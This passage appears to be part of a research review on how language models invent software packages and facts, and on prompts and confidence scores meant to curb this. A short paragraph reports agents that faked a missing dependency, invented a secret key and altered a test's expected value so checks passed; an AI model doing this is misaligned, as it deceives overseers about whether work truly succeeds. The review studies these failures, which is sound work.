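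Their prompts also show that the natural rate depends on the question. One of their seven standard openings asked for five libraries for a task, and some tasks were obscure, such as producing a report with the old IBM tool Query/400. A model may have to invent some libraries to complete the list, as with the request for five Scala libraries in *HALLUHARD*, even though the user named none. The study's rates ranged from 0.22% to 46.15% of responses, depending on the model and language.

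A model can be far more than twice as likely to accept a fictional package named in a request as to invent one in response to an ordinary request. When Churilov gave DeepSeek V3.2 ordinary JavaScript requests, 0.81% of its responses contained an invented package. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, the same model accepted all 12 fictional npm packages. The comparison is approximate because DeepSeek's service may have switched models during Churilov's test, when it returned the name of a newer model, V4 Flash.

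All five models Churilov tested invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones, but the models Dasu and colleagues tested accepted fictional npm packages more often than fictional Python ones. A rate measured with planted names is therefore a poor guide to which language is riskier in everyday use.

The rate at which a model accepts requests for nonexistent packages is a poor guide to how often users will receive an invented package, since this also depends on how often they ask for one. Suppose one request in 200 names a nonexistent package and the model always accepts it. Those requests would add only half a percentage point to the share of responses with an invented package. How often users make such requests appears to be unknown.

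Planted names may still be useful for comparing models. Models that hallucinated more on the impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on the solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64. DeepSeek-V3.2 was a large exception, with a hallucination rate of 53% on the impossible requests and 0% on the solvable ones.

The distinction also matters for slopsquatting. An attacker can collect natural hallucinations just by questioning a model, but a user must first get a planted name from somewhere, perhaps an outdated tutorial or another chatbot's answer. A programmer who copies a package name from one chatbot and asks another for a usage example may be planting the first model's hallucination in the second prompt, and should not rely on the second chatbot to detect that the package is fictional.

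Krishna and colleagues recommend that programmers name the packages they want, because this makes a model much more likely to use them. The advice is sound if the programmer has checked the name, since the model is also more likely to use a wrong name when the prompt contains it.

### Closed models

Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, and the most similar tests of such models from 2026 use somewhat different tasks. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions by Peter Gostev. The questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, but make no sense. A model passes if it clearly flags the problem and does not answer as if the question made sense.

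In the study by Dasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48% each, and DeepSeek V3.2 on only 13%. These results suggest that some closed models refuse considerably more impossible requests than the open models in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that graded the answers, which might have favoured it slightly, but the other two graders came from OpenAI and Google. More reasoning did not reliably improve results, and it made several families of models worse.

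An incoherent question contains evidence that something is wrong, but a request for a nonexistent package may not, so a high score on BullshitBench does not guarantee good results with invented names. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) similarly found that models, including GPT-5, the strongest it tested on impossible tasks, handled contradictions stated in the prompt far better than missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the task required an unavailable tool.

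Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied missing tools on a larger scale, using tasks such as retail and airline bookings. They made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful attempt had used, and told the models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks on average, the lowest rate among nine models, while the small open model Qwen3.5-9B did so with 73.9%. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about 6% of the tasks might still have been possible, so a few of the decisions to go ahead may have been right.

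Closed models also try to fix problems that no longer exist. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave coding agents reports of ten bugs that he had already fixed. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Llama 4, with 50 runs for each. They changed the correct code in 60–90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 60%.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In the first runs, where no rule prohibited replacing the package, agents using GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and two open models nearly always wrote a substitute that let the tests pass. In another project, a test required a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent made up a key, wrote a package that returned it, and then changed the test's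 expected signature to match.

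## Experiments that tell models to admit uncertainty or decline

Dasu and colleagues compared ten phrasings of a coding request, but none of the ten gave the model permission to decline. Many users add that permission themselves. The wordings differ in how much they specify:

| Instruction | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on guessing | "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about" | How sure is sure enough |
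| Permission to decline | "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'" | How sure is sure enough |
| Points | 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0.4 for declining | Nothing, if the model knows its chances |
| Confidence score | A number from 0 to 1 with each answer | What to do when the number is low |
| Appeal to care or honesty | "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based" | Whether declining is acceptable |

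Most of the evidence on these instructions comes from short factual questions, not from code.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these instructions on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that emphasizes little-known facts. Every question has a known answer, so declining indicates uncertainty rather than detection of a trick question. The main comparison used GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024.

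One prompt only asked the question. Another also allowed the model to say "I don't know", but a model that did so then had to give its best guess. Some of the guesses were right, which shows that declining sometimes withheld a correct answer. The guesses also let Zong and colleagues measure two things besides coverage and the false-answer rate. The share of errors caught is the proportion of questions the model declined, out of all those where its answer or guess was wrong. The share of correct answers kept is the proportion it answered without declining first, out of all those where its answer or guess was right.

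| Model | Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | Errors caught | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | With permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | With permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% |
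| Llama 3 8B | With permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% |

Given 1,000 of these questions, GPT-5 mini would answer about 970 without the instruction and get 517 of them wrong. With permission to decline, it would answer 290 and get 64 wrong, but its correct answers would also fall from about 453 to 226. The instruction therefore removes about two wrong answers for every correct one lost. The model's best guess would be right on more than a third of the 710 questions it declines.

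The value of that trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, permission to decline is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. An invented function might do less harm than that, but an invented package that an attacker has registered does far more.

Gemini's right answers fell less, from about 555 to 475 per 1,000 questions, while its wrong answers fell from about 444 to 229. Llama 3 8B answered only about two questions in 1,000, so it hardly ever misleads anyone but is useless as an assistant. With the same sentence in the prompt, the three models answered 29%, 70% and almost none of the questions, so somebody who adds it to a system prompt can't predict its effect without testing their own model.

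The prompt's format may explain part of this, because it asked for the best guess in the same reply as "I don't know", so a model could decline and still supply an answer. A small model may also fill in every field of a template it is shown. A plain instruction that doesn't ask for a guess might lead to fewer refusals. The GPT-5 mini results may also have come from a different model, because the paper's appendix gives `openai/gpt-5.5` as the identifier the researchers used to call it.

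### Putting a price on errors and refusals

Zong and colleagues call their own, longer prompt I-CALM. It keeps the permission to decline and adds a confidence score, five principles about honesty and evidence, and points for each response: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know".

Under this scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. Declining earns 0.4, so answering is better when p is above 0.7. In the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose, by contrast, declining earns nothing and only the penalty sets the threshold.

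Here are GPT-5 mini's results per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates and scored with these points:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 | −52 |
| Permission to decline | 226 | 64 | 710 | 446 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 338 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |

Zong and colleagues present I-CALM as the more practical prompt because it avoids the excessive refusals that simple permission causes. It gives about 138 more right answers than simple permission, but also about 136 more wrong ones. Under the point system stated in the I-CALM prompt, simple permission scores higher than I-CALM, and so would a model that declined every question. I-CALM is preferable only for users who mind refusals more, or errors less, than those points imply.

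If a model answered only when it was more than 70% sure it was right, and it judged its chances accurately, fewer than 30% of its answers would be wrong. With I-CALM, the false-answer rate was 35.5% for GPT-5 mini, 32.2% for Gemini and 51.5% for Llama.

The models also paid little attention to the size of the numbers. Zong and colleagues varied the points for declining, which should have changed how sure a model had to be:

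| Points for declining | Best to answer above | GPT-5 mini coverage | GPT-4o mini coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 54.3% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 54.4% |

Coverage should fall from row to row, but it barely changes. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%. GPT-5 mini caught 48.1% of its errors before the change and 47.4% after. When they offered 40 points for declining, so that declining always scored higher than answering, it still answered outright 68% of the questions it got right. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models likewise failed to adjust to much larger penalties.

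Offering points for declining seems to make the models more cautious, but they don't seem to calculate whether answering or declining would score higher. A company that puts "answer only if you are 90% sure" in a system prompt should therefore not expect 90% of the answers to be right, or expect much to change if it raises the figure to 95%.

### Which part of the prompt helped

Zong and colleagues built the prompt up in steps. All three versions below allow "I don't know" and ask for a confidence score. The counts are for GPT-5 mini, again per 1,000 questions:

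| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for right, −1 for wrong | 436 | 412 | 152 |
| The same, with +0.4 for declining | 401 | 288 | 311 |
| The same, with the five principles | 364 | 200 | 436 |

Offering 0.4 points for declining removed 124 wrong answers and 35 right ones, and adding the principles removed another 88 wrong and 37 right. Announcing the penalty for wrong answers had much less effect. When declining earned no points, the model answered 878 questions without the penalty and 848 with it. Telling a model that it will earn points for admitting ignorance appears to have more effect than telling it that it will lose points for mistakes.

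Zong and colleagues say that awarding points for declining to answer had the strongest effect. That fits GPT-5 mini, but for Gemini and Llama the largest single improvement came from the five principles, which include always telling the truth, making no assumptions without evidence and taking responsibility for one's words. For GPT-5 mini, each principle alone lowered the false-answer rate from 41.8% to between 36.5% and 39.5%, and all five together lowered it to 35.5%.

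The confidence score, by contrast, made the model less cautious. Without it, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, with about 65 wrong answers and 185 right ones per 1,000 questions. Simple permission produced about as many wrong answers and some 40 more right ones, so adding the points and the principles made the results worse when the model didn't also have to rate its answers.

A confidence score can also be useful without any points. In another comparison, the researchers asked for a score and had software withhold the lowest-scoring answers until the coverage matched I-CALM's. This left fewer wrong answers than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini (182 per 1,000 questions, compared with 200), but more for Gemini (233, compared with 227) and Llama (255, compared with 230).

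The paper reports that I-CALM scores an average of 28.7% higher than this method on a measure that adds the share of errors caught to the share of correct answers kept and subtracts one. With I-CALM, the score was 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, 16% higher for Gemini and 78% higher for Llama, so most of the gain comes from Llama, the weakest and oldest of the three models.

GPT-5 mini's results under all the tested combinations of points and principles lie close to a single curve, on which the false-answer rate falls as refusals increase. The wording therefore largely determines how cautious the model is, and has less influence on how well the model picks out the answers it should withhold.

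### When the model knows very little

Zong and colleagues repeated the main comparison on SimpleQA-Verified, a much harder set of factual questions. GPT-5 mini got 873 out of 1,000 wrong when it received only the question. With permission to decline, it answered 157 and got 129 of those wrong, while its correct answers fell from 127 to 28.

The number of wrong answers dropped by 85%, but the false-answer rate fell only from 87% to 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model declined almost regardless of whether it would have been right, so the answers it did give were hardly more reliable than before. With the longer I-CALM prompt, it answered 736 questions and still got 87% of them wrong.

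When the researchers added the principles, GPT-5 mini became more cautious on PopQA, especially about rare subjects. On those subjects, the share of its errors that it caught rose by 17 percentage points, while the share of its correct answers that it kept fell by 13 points. On common subjects, the first share rose by 13 points and the second fell by 9. A programmer's question about an obscure library may be similar to a question about a rare subject.

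At baseline, GPT-5 mini answered every one of the hard questions, whereas Kalai and colleagues found that it gave no answer to 63% of the questions in the closely related SimpleQA. Zong and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting and required each reply to begin with "Answer:", and either choice could have suppressed refusals. A coding tool that accepts only code in reply may have the same effect. If so, a line permitting "I don't know" would partly undo the tool's own restriction.

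### Near-perfect results with a supplied text

Hintsanen (2026) reports a much more favourable result in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, from telling three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The share of items on which they hallucinated fell from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The test had 50 items. Ten came with a text that contained the answer. In the other 40 the right response was to abstain, because the text lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt told the model to answer an unanswerable question confidently. With the instruction added, the number of contradictions in which GPT-4o mini chose one source's answer fell from ten out of ten to zero, and the number of unanswerable questions it answered confidently when told to fell from five out of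 ten to zero.

With this mixture of items, a program that always abstained would score 80% and never hallucinate, which is better than any of the three models did without the instruction. Only the ten answerable items could reveal excessive caution. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten, or 10%, but with so few items the true rate could be far higher or lower.

The task was also easier in one respect than recalling a fact, because the model could compare the question with a supplied text and had instructions for what to do when the two did not match. A request for code that uses a little-known package usually comes with no such text. The results are therefore better evidence for telling a model to stay within supplied documentation than for telling it to judge its own memory.

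Hintsanen also ran a test without any text, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, so the test measures whether the models followed the instruction. The two newer models could probably have answered many of the questions correctly.

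### Appeals to truthfulness and care

Instructions that ask for accuracy without mentioning "I don't know" have a weaker record. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with prompts such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based". The three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, now got 4–5% of the TriviaQA quiz questions wrong, and 8–12% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

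Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it gave the Arctic fox. More natural prompts, including one that told the model not to speculate, led to similar error rates.

Simhi and colleagues published no matching run without the instruction in these comparisons, so the errors do not show that asking for truth does harm or that it has no effect. The second round used one worked example instead of three, which could by itself have changed some answers. The study also tested a prompt that was full of typing errors, set a pass mark of 50% and described guessing as better than leaving a blank. Errors were more frequent under this prompt than under the prompts asking for truth in every combination of model and question set, but the difference was 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, which is small for prompts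 with such opposite messages.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to chatbots. Judging by their names, the three models were base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The scoring also counted any response other than the expected answer as an error, so admitting doubt could not improve a model's score.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, compared three wordings directly. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the titles and years of 1,004 academic papers and asked who wrote them. One prompt was purely practical, one stressed care and accuracy in support of a researcher's learning, and one cast the model as a seasoned expert. The error score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both invented and missing authors, hardly moved:

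| Wording | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Practical | 0.864 |
| Care and accuracy | 0.862 |
| Seasoned expert | 0.868 |

All three prompts required a list of names and gave the model no way to decline. Telling a model to be careful cannot help it produce an author's name that it is unable to recall, and here it could not lead the model to decline instead of guessing badly. This may be why the principles in I-CALM did so much better. They also appealed to honesty, but the prompt gave the model an honest alternative to guessing.

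Changing the task had a much larger effect than changing the tone. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-4o choose between four lists of authors, it reached 79% accuracy, after a correction for lucky guesses, even on papers with no more than two citations. Unaided, it had recalled almost none of those papers' authors. The choice was easier because the wrong lists were random names from the same field. When the researchers swapped in people who had really worked with the first author, results fell but stayed far above chance. For code, this suggests that a model may do better at choosing a real function name from a list than at producing one from memory, provided that someone has put the real name on the list.

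### Questions that nobody could answer

A request involving a nonexistent package calls for another kind of caution, because no amount of knowledge would make it answerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 sets of questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable items. Some rest on a false premise, and these are the closest to a request for invented software. Others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it, or have no agreed answer.

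The 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, did badly on most kinds of unanswerable question, and larger models did hardly better than small ones. Extra reasoning training lowered the abstention rate by 24% on average. Reasoning models often filled in the missing information themselves, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A larger reasoning budget improved performance on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse.

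Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt can make models decline to answer more often. They do not consider this a solution, because they think the models still fail to reason about uncertainty.

AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only in part. Dasu and colleagues would classify some of these replies as hedged compliance. A system prompt that mainly taught a model to add warnings could therefore improve its score on AbstentionBench without reducing the amount of invented code in its answers.

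### A direct test on code

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried such an instruction on programming tasks. They told each model to write a program only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to output "I don't know". The prompt described a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining. They used four small open models that specialize in code: CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and OpenCoder 8B.

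The paper shows one example, in which the task was to check whether a number can be written as the difference of two squares. OpenCoder did not decline, and instead wrote a program that checks for the sum of two squares. For 7, the right answer is yes, because 7 is 16 − 9, but a correct check for sums would answer no, because no two squares add up to 7.

Rathnasuriya and Yang report that all four models tended to produce a program even when the prompt allowed them to defer, but they give no rates. One wrong program shows only that the instruction sometimes fails, which would be true even if it caught nine out of ten errors. On a version of this task set with stricter tests, OpenCoder normally solves 269 of 378 tasks and fails 109. To judge the instruction, we would need to know how many of the 109 failures it turned into refusals and how many of the 269 successes it lost.

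The example is also an ordinary bug, not an invented name, so this evidence doesn't show whether permission to decline works better for packages and functions. Other code studies tested related instructions but don't settle the question. Yuan and colleagues told every system to return an empty list if it was unsure of a skill's name. Many systems still invented names, but the study didn't test any without the instruction for comparison. Ashik and colleagues told models to check for invented arguments, but only together with other instructions about reasoning.

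The results for factual questions will probably carry over imperfectly to code. A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, and Zong and colleagues leave replies with several claims to future work. A program may depend on ten names from a library. If a model is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A rule to answer only above 95% would then rule out the whole program, even though each name in it is very probably real. It might be more useful to give the programmer the code with the doubtful names marked, to look up before running it.

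## How well models' own doubts match their errors in code

Warnings about doubtful names help only if they appear beside the names that are wrong. If a chatbot writes "please verify" beside ten correct lines but not beside an eleventh that contains an invented function, the programmer checks the ten good lines and trusts the bad one. Models seldom give such warnings unprompted. Dasu and colleagues classed only 19% of the hallucinations they counted as hedged compliance. An instruction can produce more warnings, but they will mark the errors only if the model's confidence is lower where its code is wrong.

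### Confidence scores and failing programs

In a paper published in October 2026, Rathnasuriya and Yang, who also tried the "I don't know" prompt on code, measured how well doubts matched errors in the same four small open models. The models attempted short Python tasks from two sets with strict tests, HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+ (378 tasks). The researchers computed 23 uncertainty scores, six from the prompt alone and 17 from the finished programs. Of those 17, some measure the probability the model gave its own tokens, some measure how much up to ten programs for the same task differ from each other, and two come from asking a model to judge whether the program would pass.

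They rated each score by its AUC (area under the curve). Pick one failing and one passing program at random; the AUC is the chance that the score ranks the failing one as riskier. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. These are the best results in each setting:

| Model | HumanEval+, before writing | HumanEval+, after writing | MBPP+, before writing | MBPP+, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
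| CodeLlama 7B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Even these figures overstate how well the models' doubts match their errors, because each comes from the best of several scores, and which score was best varied from case to case. The score that did best for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ was no better than chance for CodeLlama and OpenCoder on the same tasks. The samples are also small. OpenCoder failed only 36 HumanEval+ tasks, so its 0.64 could plausibly be from about 0.53 to 0.75.

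About 29 of every 100 programs OpenCoder writes for MBPP+ fail. With an AUC of 0.66, a tool that marked the 20 riskiest-looking programs out of 100 would catch about nine of those failures and miss the other 20, assuming the scores of passing and failing programs follow bell curves of equal width. Marking 20 programs at random would catch about six.

Asking a model to act as judge was among the weaker methods. Its scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, and below 0.55 in six of the eight settings. Of the methods in the study, this one is the most similar to a user asking a chatbot whether its code will work.

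Comparing several programs for the same task was little better at revealing errors, although inconsistency was a useful sign of error when GPT-5 answered factual questions twice. Two programs can look quite different but behave identically, so differences in their text may not indicate an error. A model can also fail consistently. Rathnasuriya and Yang let each model try every MBPP+ task 50 times, and about 45 to 90 of the 378 tasks remained unsolved, depending on the model. For most tasks, a model either succeeded reliably or never succeeded.

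### Looking for doubt inside a program

A confidence score for the whole program might hide one uncertain line, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also averaged the confidence of the least certain tenth of each program's tokens. This is closer to what a tool would need to flag individual names. On MBPP+, the average was 0.550 for OpenCoder's passing programs and 0.542 for its failing ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

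On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks call functions from 139 libraries, the signal pointed the wrong way for two of the models:

| Model | Least certain tokens, passing programs | Least certain tokens, failing programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.455 | 0.574 |

A rule that accepted only the most certain 10% of CodeLlama's or Qwen2.5-Coder's programs would have accepted 114 programs, all wrong. On MBPP+, the same rule raised CodeLlama's success rate from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise against reusing one model's confidence threshold for another model, or one task's threshold for a different kind of task.

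Repetitive or malformed replies may explain the reversal on BigCodeBench, because models tend to assign near-certain probability to the tokens in such replies. CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks, and the confidence of their failing programs varied widely. Some of those failures could be replies of this kind. If so, the result is weaker evidence about confident mistakes in otherwise reasonable code.

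A more general problem with using token probabilities to find errors is that a low probability often means only that several wordings would work equally well. A model choosing between the variable names `result` and `output` may give each 40%, and either is fine. But an invented package can be the most probable continuation. *Special Delivery! Investigating the Prevalence, Causes, and Mitigation Methods of Package Hallucination*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, describes most of the invented packages in its study this way. In that case, a tool that highlighted improbable tokens would mark the harmless variable name and miss the invented package.

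### Correcting the scale of confidence

CodeLlama's average token confidence on MBPP+ was above 90%, but 46% of its programs passed. Software can correct such overconfidence afterwards by using past results to match each confidence score to a success rate. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried two standard methods, testing each on programs they had not used to fit it.

They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of passing and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better. Correction reduced CodeLlama's score from 0.459 to 0.248, which looks like a large improvement. But a forecaster who gave every program a 46% chance would score

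0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.248

The corrected confidence was only about 0.1% better than using the model's overall success rate. The largest gain for any combination of model, score and method was 4.1%. A coding tool could accurately label each of CodeLlama's programs "46% likely to work", but giving them all the same label wouldn't help anyone decide which to check.

Training models to follow instructions did not make their confidence a reliable sign of whether their code was correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on MBPP+, using AUC to measure how well confidence separated passing programs from failing ones (0.5 is chance). OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92 after tuning, and its AUC stayed close to 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.57.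 Its base version had been slightly more confident in failing programs than in passing ones, and tuning reversed this. Tuning can therefore make confidence more informative, though the result here was still poor.

Models' internal activity may be a better guide to errors in their code than their token probabilities. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, activity in many of the middle and later layers had a higher effective rank for failing programs, meaning it was spread over more independent directions. Rathnasuriya and Yang call this exploratory. Effective rank tends to grow with the length of a text, so the pattern could be partly because failing programs were longer.

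These results are weak evidence about how well Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra can judge whether a function name is real. They all come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a failing program usually contains an ordinary bug rather than something the model invented.

### Asking about a package afterwards

Models do much better when asked whether a particular package exists. Spracklen and colleagues showed models package names the models had invented earlier, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek identified them as fictitious with 80% accuracy. According to the *Special Delivery!* poster, three of the four models they tested recognised their own inventions more than 75% of the time. The models had earlier used these names without any caveat, and Spracklen and colleagues regard the contrast as a sign that the models are internally inconsistent.

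 A model can use this ability to correct its own code. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), GPT-4o-mini first wrote code for a random selection of programming questions. The researchers then had it list the packages in its own code, confirm which ones existed, and write the code again using only those. For comparison, they also tried a single prompt designed to reduce invented packages. The counts of real packages below follow from the published totals:

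| Method | Real packages | Invented packages | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 1,779 | 146 | 7.6% |
| Single prompt | 1,308 | 90 | 6.4% |
| Confirm, then rewrite | about 1,510 | 57 | 3.6% |

The single prompt removed 56 invented packages and 471 real ones, so it mostly made the model use fewer packages. Confirmation removed 89 invented packages and about 270 real ones. Losing a real package does no harm if the new code works without it, and rewriting might have removed some invented packages even without the check. Still, the model's answers about its own packages evidently contained information that it did not use with the single prompt.

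### False alarms

Spracklen and colleagues recommend that coding tools show confidence scores, because a confident tone gives the user no reason to doubt an invented name. Whether programmers would act on these scores depends partly on how often the scores are right. A detection rate of 80% doesn't show this, since a model that called every package fictitious would detect all of its invented ones.

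Suppose a model names 1,000 packages, 40 of them invented, and later recognises 80% of the inventions:

| Real packages wrongly marked | Correct marks | False alarms | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 192 | 14% |
| 5% | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 1% | 32 | 10 | 76% |

In the top row, a programmer who looked up every package name marked as doubtful would find a real package six times out of seven, and might soon stop checking. Leading models rarely invent packages, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct marks. Weaker models invent packages more often, so at the same false-alarm rate a smaller share of their marks would be wrong.

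New software would add to the false alarms, because a package published after the model's training data ends is as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one.

### Why a name is easier to judge than a program

A model asked whether a package exists only has to recognise the one name in the question and answer yes or no. Whether a program works depends on every name in it, how the parts fit together, and inputs the programmer may not have mentioned.

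In one example from Rathnasuriya and Yang, the task required comparing every pair of items in a list. CodeLlama wrote one program that did so and another that compared only neighbouring items, with similar average confidence in both. Each line of the faulty program is ordinary, valid code, and the mistake is a missing comparison, so a tool that marks doubtful lines has nothing obvious to mark. To find the mistake, a reader has to work out what the program does with a list such as 1, 5, 1.1, where the two closest numbers are not neighbours.

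Asking separately also removes the influence of the original task. Hu and colleagues found that models often get a question wrong even when they answer the relevant facts correctly on their own. They also tested models on 500 everyday choices. In one, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, although the car has to get there too. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. A similar tendency towards familiar code could explain why models invent packages that they later recognise as fictitious, but the package experiments were not designed to test this.

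Invented parameters probably fall somewhere in between. Whether a parameter exists is still a question about a single name, but the answer can depend on the library's version, and far less has been written about any one parameter than about the package as a whole.

### How often current models guess

The most recent figures for leading models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of questions with short factual answers from six fields, including software engineering, which models answer without search or other tools. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

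The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator. It counts only questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (the lowest of any model), 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

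The rate hides how much each model knows. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these it is possible to work out roughly what a user would receive for 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
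| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

The last rate follows from Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% was not the highest among leading models that autumn. Gemini 4 Argon has the same net score because it gives 20 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5.1. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 close to zero.

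These differences arose even though the models were probably all allowed to decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the original benchmark, used a system prompt telling models to be clear if they did not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". If the current version keeps that prompt, one model guesses on 4% of the questions it cannot answer correctly and another on 59%, despite the same instruction. Each company's training would then matter far more than the instruction.

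Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older question set. On the current set, it then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing the two sets requires some care because the October revision removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Jackson and colleagues found that among the open models of 2025, larger ones knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

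The software questions are similar to ones a programmer might have while writing code. One asks which option of Python's `-X` flag has the same effect as the environment variable `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX`. The answer is `pycache_prefix`. A model that guessed could easily invent a convincing alternative. Another asks in which version of NumPy a function began to accept an empty list. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong because the full answer is "1.5.0", so some software answers counted as hallucinations are only imprecise.

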